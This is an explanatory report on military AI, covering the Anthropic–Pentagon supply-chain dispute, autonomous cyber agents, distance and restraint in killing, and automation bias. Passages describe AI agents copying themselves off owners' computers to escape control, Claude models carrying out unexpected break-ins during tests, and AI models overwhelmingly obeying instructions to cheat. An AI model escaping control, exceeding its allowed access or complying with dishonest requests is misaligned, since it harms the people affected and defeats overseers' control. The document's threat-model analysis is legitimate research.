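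Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law, not the supplier, should limit what the military does with a product. It also worried that the supplier might interfere with an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its guardrails, and wrote that the company's questions about a military operation abroad had raised doubts about whether it would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

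On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first moved against Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.

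On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". The ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the court said the Pentagon could not be expected to use a version that never changes. In ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026),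 Hegseth praises the ruling and Anthropic says it is considering further review.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against deceptive sabotage, not against a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, shares this concern and calls the ruling a troubling precedent.

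Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

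The Pentagon feared a model that would refuse or stop working at the wrong moment, while Anthropic feared a model that would carry out a job it was not fit for. Neither case depends on a robot revolt. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed from July onwards support its claim that models are unreliable. They also support the argument of the government's lawyers, who told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Anthropic misjudged its own models' behaviour in July, despite having far better access to them than any customer has.

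### Whether hacking agents are the greater danger

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that loss of control is more likely with military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own than with armed robots. They compare a rogue armed robot to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A cyber agent needs neither and could copy itself to computers in many countries. Defenders could not be sure they had stopped it until they had found every copy.

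They also explain why governments might build such agents despite the danger. A state could threaten its rivals with an agent that can attack electricity, water and fuel supplies. A small state might want one that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the state's leadership, which would be much cheaper than a nuclear arsenal. Governments racing to build these agents may deploy them before testing them properly.

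Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They concede that a model spread over many distant computers would run slowly and be hard to coordinate, but they consider these engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

They answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision, especially when an enemy is trying to deceive them. They reply that computers exchange clearly labelled data, which is easier to interpret than a camera image of a battlefield, and that two simple malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though they could not adapt. The second is that defenders would notice a large model copying itself. They reply that thieves have often taken hundreds of gigabytes without anyone noticing in time.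 Finally, someone might propose a ban, but a government could not easily verify it because states keep their hacking tools secret and code is easy to copy.

The reply about fragility is only partly convincing. WannaCry and NotPetya show that uncontrolled software can do enormous damage, but they did not plan or adapt to countermeasures. A security researcher largely halted WannaCry within days by registering a web address that the program checked. An adaptive agent might be harder to stop, but it would be much larger and would need powerful computers, which use a lot of electricity and belong to someone who can switch them off. This limits a rogue model in roughly the way fuel limits a tank, although a model small enough to run on ordinary machines would largely avoid the limit.

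Later events have strengthened the paper's case in one way. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought such agents were weakest at planning and completing a whole operation. By December 2026, two OpenAI models could do this against AISI's hardest test network, although it had no active defenders. The year's real break-ins also all came from software agents, and no armed robot did anything comparable.

Their argument still depends on an AI copying itself off its owner's computers. Anthropic found that Claude had not done this, or deliberately tried to escape, in the three cases it reported in July. A hacking agent that stays on its owner's computers is easy to switch off once someone notices it, and the break-ins of 2026 ended when the test runs did.

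Dubber and Lazar are probably right that software agents are a more likely danger than armed robots, because the agents already understand more and depend less on supplies. But Dubber and Lazar have not shown that this danger is likely in absolute terms. The two dangers could also combine, since an agent that can break into networks might not need anyone to give it weapons. It would face the obstacles that have so far kept human hackers from firing an enemy's drones, and people would still have to recharge and reload any drones it captured.

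## How distance from the victim and from danger weakens restraint

People worried about killing without restraint long before weapons could choose their own targets. Someone who attacks through a screen is far from the victim and usually out of danger. The distance might make it easier to kill, and leaders might find it easier to start a war when their soldiers are safe, because they won't have to explain soldiers' deaths to voters and families.

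### Grossman's claim and the firing figures behind it

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argued in *On Killing* (1995) that most people strongly resist killing another person, and that this resistance weakens with distance. It is strongest in people who kill with a knife or their bare hands, and weakest in bomber crews and artillery teams. According to extracts from the book on the blog Isegoria, distance can also be emotional, as when a soldier despises the enemy as inferior, or mechanical, as when a soldier sees the victim only as a shape in a thermal sight.

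Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who wrote in 1947 that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Grossman took this to mean that most riflemen could not bring themselves to kill. He credited new training methods with raising the firing rate above 90% by the Vietnam War.

Marshall said he had interviewed the men of hundreds of infantry companies soon after combat. But in 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notes showed no sign that he had calculated firing rates. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. A critic in Small Wars Journal writes that Marshall's claim can be disproved, and that biology, psychology and military history give little support to the idea of an innate resistance to killing. The critic still calls Grossman's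 work on physical distance "extremely insightful".

The claim about distance could be true even if Marshall made up his numbers, because it is about how reluctance changes with range, not how many men fire. Military history is a poor way to test it because getting close to an enemy is also dangerous. A rifleman who keeps his head down may be reluctant to kill or afraid of dying. Grossman also cites the military historian John Keegan's observation that blades caused less than 1% of the wounds at the Somme in 1916, but shells and machine guns stopped most attackers before they could get close enough to use a bayonet.

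### How close Milgram's volunteers were to their victim

In a laboratory, researchers can move the victim closer without putting anyone in danger. In 1961 and 1962 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after every mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

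*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results of 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 volunteers in total. The five versions most relevant to distance had 40 volunteers each.

| Where the learner was | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, without crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
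| Same room, with the volunteer holding the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Next room, crying out, while someone else gave the shocks and the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 (93%) |

Obedience fell when volunteers were in the same room as the learner, but hardly changed when they only heard the learner's cries through a wall. It was highest when volunteers did not have to give the shock themselves. Emotional closeness also reduced obedience. When the learner was a friend or relative, only 3 of 20 volunteers continued to the final shock, even though the learner was in the next room.

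In another version, the learner was again in the next room, but the experimenter let volunteers choose the shock level. Only 1 volunteer in 40 went up to 450 volts. Distance seems to have made it easier for people to obey a cruel order, but it led few of them to be cruel without one.

Milgram ran these versions one after another with small groups, and recordings show that his experimenter often departed from the script. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a better-controlled test by the Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb. They randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements of rooms and, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts. When the learner was in the room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every order (71%), compared with 70 of 80 (88%) when the learner was elsewhere.

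The experimenter's distance had the opposite effect and reduced obedience. Of 80 people, 69 obeyed fully with the experimenter in the room, and 59 of 80 did with the experimenter next door. Obedience was highest when the experimenter was present and the learner was not. A drone pilot who works in a control room beside a superior is in roughly this situation. An infantryman on patrol, by contrast, may be closer to the person he shoots than to the officer who gave the order.

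Milgram's results are open to doubt because his volunteers may not have believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average. Volunteers may also have found a learner in the same room more convincing than a voice through a wall. If so, part of the effect of closeness was an effect of belief. Other researchers, writing in Scientific American, reanalysed Milgram's data and found strong evidence against the idea that people obeyed because they saw through the deception. Both findings can be true if disbelief made the shocks somewhat stronger but does not explain most of the obedience.

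### Killing ladybirds by video link

Milgram's volunteers never thought they were operating a weapon. In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues published an experiment a little closer to remote killing, though with insects. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes how the researchers showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, chosen because many people find them cute or lucky. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. Each student received ten in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill all ten.

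Some students sat two feet from the machine. The others operated it from another room, where they could see and hear it over a video link. Half of this remote group believed it was in the same building, and half believed it was across the country. Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than the remote group. Remote students who thought the machine was across the country did not kill significantly more than those who thought it was nearby.

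If people respond to weapons as these students did to the video link, a camera does not restore all the restraint that comes from being there. A pilot in a cellar a few kilometres from the front might then feel about as remote from the victim as one on another continent. But students who kill ladybirds more readily over a video link may not feel the same about killing a person, and soldiers differ from students in training, motives and fear of the enemy. Rutchick's experiment complements Milgram's because nobody ordered the students to kill after the first two ladybirds, so remoteness affected a choice they made freely.

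### Drone crews who watch for hours

The crews of large American drones such as the Predator and Reaper are often thousands of kilometres from the people they kill, and they drive home at the end of their shifts. Yet they see their targets far better than most bomber crews did. They may follow a man for days, see him with his children, kill him, and then keep the camera on the site to count the bodies.

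*On Killing* suggests that people who see their victims only on a screen would feel little reluctance to kill them. According to *Drone Personnel* (2017), academic writers have often gone further, treating drone crews as videogame players or as modern versions of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations from behind a desk. One writer it quotes says that crews are connected to the battlefield by wireless or cable, but not emotionally or psychologically.

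Some crew members describe something different. Brandon Bryant, who operated cameras and targeting lasers for the US Air Force, has told reporters that one of his crew's first strikes took off a man's leg. He said he watched in infrared as the man bled to death and the blood cooled until it was the same colour as the ground. Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for lasting distress over doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values.

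Medical records are less dramatic than such interviews. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who studied health data for the US armed forces, compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. Over about eight years, roughly 8% of the drone pilots and 6% of the others had a newly recorded mental health problem. The rates no longer differed significantly once Otto and Webber adjusted for age, time in service, deployments and earlier problems.

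Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators for a 2014 paper and found that 4.3% had symptoms serious enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10 to 18% typically found in studies of troops returning from deployment. Drone crews seem to suffer about as much as other aircrew and less than soldiers who have been in danger on the ground. The true rates may be higher, because aircrew who report symptoms can lose permission to fly. Some of the strain comes from night shifts and long hours. A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress also does not measure moral injury.

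None of this shows that watching makes crews hold back. Bryant's distress came after the missile hit. Many of Milgram's volunteers were visibly upset and asked whether they had to go on, then pressed the next switch. To measure restraint, researchers would need to compare how often these crews and other aircrew decline or delay strikes their superiors want, but air forces do not publish those figures.

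### When nobody watches the victim

A Reaper drone's crew watches people on video because somebody has to find the target. If software finds the target, a person can launch the weapon without seeing who is there. Nobody then sees a fighter drop his rifle or a child walk into the frame, so the user loses a chance to hold back that the video feed gives a drone crew. The user may also avoid the distress of seeing the result.

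Artillery crews have long fired at people they can't see, so autonomous drones are less new in this respect than they seem. But an observer often watches where the shells land and can tell the gunners to stop. The users of the Zaporizhzhia drone had no equivalent, because the drone could not send back pictures.

People can still feel guilt for deaths they did not see. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and later felt immense guilt over it. The philosopher Günther Anders warned him in a 1959 letter that technology could let people do terrible things "unknowingly and indirectly". Eatherly could feel guilty because he knew what the bomb had done, and people around the world were talking about it. Someone who launches a dozen drones at a district may never learn which of them killed anyone.

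At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, several speakers predicted that autonomous weapons would make this detachment worse. According to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, the computer scientist Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni said that users far from the fighting do not see the consequences in the same way, and that the machines' speed can leave them unaware of what is being decided. Neil Renic expected routine to make operators less able and less inclined to question the system. These predictions are reasonable, and Milgram's experiment gives them some support, since 37 of his volunteers let someone else give the shock, but nobody has yet tested them on the users of autonomous weapons. Letting the machine choose the target may weaken judgement in other ways too.

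### Drone pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson

Kherson, in southern Ukraine, is on the right bank of the Dnipro River, within range of small Russian drones on the other side. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine investigated drone attacks there and concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the attacks began in July 2024 and hit the city and 16 other localities along more than 100 kilometres of the river. They had killed almost 150 civilians by the time of the report, according to official Ukrainian figures.

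The pilots watched live video from the drones' cameras and deliberately attacked people who were plainly civilians, including people on foot, in cars and in ambulances. The Commission relied on more than 300 videos, over 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram, and 91 interviews with victims, witnesses and local officials, according to the Kyiv Independent. The Commission found that the attacks were part of a coordinated state policy to terrorise the population and drive it out. Russia denies targeting civilians.

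The Commission then found the same pattern over a much larger area. In a September 2025 statement, published as UN Ukraine's *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025), it described attacks along 300 kilometres of the right bank. In October it concluded that the attacks in the Dnipropetrovsk, Kherson and Mykolaiv regions also amounted to the crime of forcible transfer of population, according to UN News' *Russian army committing murder in Ukraine* (2025).

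Distance alone doesn't easily explain these killings. The pilots were far enough away to be fairly safe, but they could see whom they were attacking and could usually turn the drone away until the last seconds. Rutchick's remote students also watched over a video link, so the Kherson killings don't contradict his finding that a screen weakens restraint. But Russian soldiers had murdered civilians at close range in Bucha, near Kyiv, in March 2022. Orders, hatred and confidence that nobody will punish them can lead people to kill civilians from any distance.

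Keeping a human in the loop can prevent deaths that nobody wanted, but the attacks also show that it doesn't protect civilians from a pilot who wants to kill them. The pilots had most of what campaigners mean by meaningful human control, but they lacked accountability, because a pilot has little reason to expect his government to punish him for carrying out its own policy.

### Whether safe attackers start more wars

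Distance from danger affects a different group, the political leaders who decide whether to go to war. In a democracy, leaders who send soldiers to war risk losing votes if some are killed. Political scientists call the public's reluctance to accept such losses *casualty aversion*. Critics of drones argue that leaders lose this reason for restraint when they can use a weapon that puts none of their own soldiers at risk.

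Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested the argument on more than 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 12 versions of an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen, then said how strongly they approved of the attack. The versions differed in the forces used (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and in the purpose, which was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, or protect a government from its domestic opponents. About 300 people read each version.

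People approved of drones more than ground troops for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was to stop mass killings. But the differences were small. Average approval was a little below "somewhat approve" for drone strikes and slightly lower when the story mentioned ground troops instead, a gap about as large as the one between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

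A later experiment casts doubt on even this modest effect. People who read about a drone strike may also assume, for example, that the conflict is too dangerous for ground forces. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated the study three times, changing only the stories, which now led readers to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed. In real life, leaders choose weapons for strategic reasons, and the public may draw conclusions from the choice. Drones might therefore still affect opinion, but sparing soldiers may not be the main reason.

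Polls also suggest that people care whether an attack will work. In a July 2014 poll that Walsh and Schulzke discuss, far more Americans preferred to strike the Islamic State with drones and cruise missiles than with piloted aircraft, but even more wanted to use both.

Voters rarely decide whether to attack. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research that found American presidents and national security officials more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Low risk can also help a leader act without the legislature's approval. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the American role in the air campaign over Libya did not amount to "hostilities" that needed its approval, partly because there were no US ground troops and no serious threat of US casualties. The campaign used many piloted aircraft as well as drones, so this restraint had already weakened before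 unmanned weapons took over much of the fighting.

Outside the United States, the evidence comes mainly from wars rather than surveys. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that cheap drones tempt states to seize territory or reopen frozen conflicts. Azerbaijan seems to be an example. In 2020 it used Turkish and Israeli drones to retake much of the land it had lost to Armenian forces in the 1990s. But the war was still risky, since about 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died, and Azerbaijan also had oil money, a Turkish ally and an old grievance.

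Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones make conflicts longer, deadlier, harder to resolve and more likely to draw in other countries. They note that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. But governments may buy drones because they expect long wars, so a link between drones and long wars doesn't show which caused the other. Some governments also care much less about casualties than the critics assume. Russia, for example, has continued its war in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of its soldiers being killed or wounded.

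Making a drone autonomous may add little to this effect. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the pilots in their stories were already safe, so a more advanced drone could not protect them further. Autonomy could do more to protect the pilots of small drones in Ukraine, who often work within a few kilometres of the front and are targets themselves. It could also let a country attack where jamming would defeat piloted drones, without sending people instead.

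Making it easier to use force is not always bad. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that governments might intervene more readily to stop a massacre if they did not have to risk their own soldiers. In their experiment, though, people were no more willing to intervene with drones than with piloted aircraft.

### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

Once a crisis has begun, it may be easier to contain if the aircraft involved has no pilot. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone near its border with Syria, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

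Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this difference in seven war games with 28 players, all with military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending a strike would be exactly the three that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35. An Army colonel on one of those three teams said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams chose diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force. One drone-team player asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and his team agreed that it was not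 going to war over a Predator.

Anger was only part of the reason, since players on both sides of the experiment talked more about deterring the next attack and protecting America's reputation than about revenge. The drone costs about $4 million and the MC-12 about $17 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned money. In a separate survey of 158 US military officers, Lin-Greenberg found the same preference for a milder response to losing a drone than a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived.

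All of these people were American, and nearly all the players were soldiers, while elected leaders usually make such decisions. Losing a crew also doesn't always lead to a strike. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people. The United States moved a large force into the area but did not attack.

The best real-world test involving a president came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Donald Trump prepared strikes on three Iranian sites but called them off, by his account ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He wrote that this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack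 instead. The World (2022) also attributes the restraint mainly to the lack of a crew, though Trump, who had long criticised American wars in the Middle East, had other reasons to avoid a war.

Rivals are also more likely to attack a weapon if its loss would matter less to its owners. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. States may send drones on flights they would consider too risky for a crew. In a book quoted by Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they give rivals new ways to clash without going to war.

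Whether this makes war less likely depends on how many more clashes there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses one crewed aircraft a year to a rival and each loss has a 10% chance of starting a war. If it switches to drones and loses five a year, each with a 1% chance, the yearly risk falls to about 5%. If it loses twenty a year, the risk rises to about 18%. No one has good figures for how many drones would be lost or how likely each loss would be to start a war. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to stop holding back if the losses begin to cripple its operations.

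On present evidence, unmanned weapons probably make it somewhat easier to begin small attacks, but their effect on the decision to start a major war is uncertain. The evidence that states retaliate less for a lost drone is more consistent, though it covers only attacks on the machines, not how people respond when a drone kills someone on their side.

Six months after Trump called off the strikes on Iran, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed an Iranian-backed militia that it blamed for the attack, and the militia's supporters stormed the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani outside Baghdad's airport. The drone strike put no American pilot in danger, but five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and more than 100 of them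 suffered brain injuries.

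## How approving a machine's choice of target replaces judging it

Some military software only proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. It isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person has to approve each strike. But if that person approves whatever the software proposes, the result for the people targeted is much the same as if the weapon were autonomous.

### One target, from data to strike

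An army looking for members of an armed group in a city might collect phone records, intercepted messages and aerial images. Software would then score each resident by how closely their data matches that of known members. A man could score highly because he shares a phone with his brother, who is a fighter. An analyst would review the man's file, a commander would approve an attack, and an aircrew would bomb the address.

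| Stage | What somebody should decide | How judgement can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes in | Whether the information is relevant and still true | Nobody updates an old record |
| Software gives a score | How high a score has to be before anyone acts on it | Commanders who want more targets lower the threshold |
| Analyst reviews the file | Whether this man is a fighter | The analyst only checks that the file matches the man |
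| Commander approves | Whether the attack is lawful and worth the expected harm to civilians | The commander assumes that the analyst has checked |
| Crew attacks | Whether the scene still fits the order | The crew has only a set of coordinates |

The threshold is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting. If lowering it from 90 to 70 adds 4,000 names to the list, whoever lowered it has made a decision about 4,000 people without looking at any of them.

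Adding reviewers helps only if they check independently, which the Patriot's crew and computer did not do before the Tornado shootdown. Suppose each of three people would miss 30% of the software's mistakes. If each examines the evidence independently, 2.7% of the mistakes get past all three. If the second and third approve whatever the first approved, 30% do.

### Believing the machine and blaming the machine

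Two psychological causes can lead someone to approve a target without judging it. The first is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. This is a mistake about facts, as when an analyst believes a man is a fighter because the software scored him as one.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the mental steps by which people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do. An analyst may feel that the death is not their responsibility because the software chose the man and the commander ordered the strike. Neutral language can make this disengagement easier, since it is easier to "clear a nomination" than to approve the killing of someone's son.

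An analyst with automation bias should start checking more carefully when shown proof that the software makes mistakes, but a disengaged analyst may already know about the mistakes and approve the target anyway. Better training and clearer screens might therefore help with automation bias, while correcting disengagement requires someone to hold the analyst responsible. Neither remedy helps an analyst who has no time to read the file.

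### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a machine that had no information about the targets. They told volunteers they were taking part in a simulated drone war and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had.

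A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was random, and nobody told the volunteers whether their answers were right.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
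| Went against their own first answer on whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Volunteers were as likely to follow a projection as a life-sized robot in the room. In the second experiment, which ran online, volunteers changed their answers 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, and 68% of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed with speech and gestures. People were somewhat more reluctant to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they still cared about the distinction.

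Changing one's mind is not always a mistake. If two advisers disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the chance that the volunteer is right and *q* the chance that the robot is. If their errors are independent, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

A volunteer who is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should conclude, when the two disagree, that the robot has a 68% chance of being right, and switch. But the robot was actually right only half the time, so its chance of being right in such a disagreement was 35%. The volunteers wrongly assumed, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

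Analysts in a war may be in a similar position, because an army that bombs a house doesn't always find out who was inside. But the experiments can't show that people trust machines more than other people, since no volunteer received advice from a human. Holbrook and colleagues also say that their task is nothing like how armies identify threats.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared machine advice with human advice and asked whether knowing about AI protects people from relying on it too much. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. After five practice rounds, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds they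 then received advice, which might be right or wrong, after which they could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either with "extensive testing and training" or still in training.

People followed a well-trained human adviser most often. When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an algorithm than a human. They seem to expect a partly trained algorithm to give better advice than a partly trained person.

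Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score, and found that people with middling scores relied on AI most. They changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. A short course on AI could therefore make soldiers rely on it more.

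The top of that curve is less certain than the rest because the study had few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. The differences are also modest, and changing an answer doesn't necessarily show bias. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many would have done well to take good advice. Because the percentages include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent, they can't be compared with those of Holbrook and colleagues.

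### Asking for wrongdoing without spelling it out

Automation bias can't explain what people do when they know they are doing wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied cheating for money. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others chose the instructions for a machine that reported for them. The table gives approximate results from the first study, which had 597 participants.

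| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, after the participant wrote a rule for each number | 75% |
| A machine, after the participant chose example data to train it | 50% |
| A machine, after the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in almost the same way. The less exactly participants had to describe the lie, the more of them asked for one. Turning a dial towards profit let them state only a goal, whereas writing a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6" made them spell out the lie.

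When people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked humans for. The vagueness of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. About half of the humans told to cheat refused, although they would have earned money by complying, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models that are now old. Explicit prohibitions made the models cheat less but usually did not stop them.

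*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* reports something similar about generosity. People dividing money with a stranger could involve an AI in the decision, and those who did gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI, as were people who assigned it more of the responsibility. Since participants chose whether to involve it, some may have done so because they already meant to give less. That would still fit moral disengagement, because people who are happy to be selfish don't need an excuse.

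Cheating a researcher out of a few cents is very different from killing someone. The closest military equivalent to the dial is the score threshold. A commander who demands more targets may know that the list will then include more innocent people, without ever having to name any of them.

### Whether trained soldiers would do the same

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for soldiers in their experiment, because identifying aircraft with a decision aid is a job for relatively junior personnel. Tests on military trainees give some reason to doubt their argument.

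Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away and watched 12 short films in which a stranger produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. On-screen labels, made to look like AI output, identified the object correctly, wrongly or not at all. The trainees were right 78% of the time when the films were clear and 69% when they were blurred. The labels had no significant effect in either case.

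Many of the trainees said that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, but Holbrook's volunteers had no way of finding out when the robot was wrong. The trainees could also look at the object for themselves, and some complained that the 20-second films gave them too much time. An analyst who reads a score based on months of phone data can't check it with a glance at the screen, and is probably in a position more like that of Holbrook's volunteers. Only 27 people watched the blurred films, so the Australian test could also have missed a moderate effect.

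In *Robots in the moral loop*, American cadets were wary of a robot that gave them moral advice. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others treated its advice as one source of information among several. Targeting software avoids this suspicion because it doesn't offer moral advice. It labels the man with his brother's phone a probable fighter. That label looks like a fact, and the moral conclusion seems to follow from it.

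People's choices also depend on the setting. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, gave Air Force cadets and civilian students a simulated drone mission in which they could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants were less willing to sacrifice someone of higher social value, and this effect was particularly strong in military missions. A laboratory task about dice or flashing symbols may miss such effects.

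Military training might also change how responsible people feel. Psychologists can measure this indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people tend to judge the gap shorter when they feel they caused the result. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, volunteers gave shocks to another person, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders. Orders affected junior cadets and civilian students differently, so results from one group may not hold for the other. Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) developed a task in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* for studying how autonomous systems affect people's sense of agency and moral decisions.

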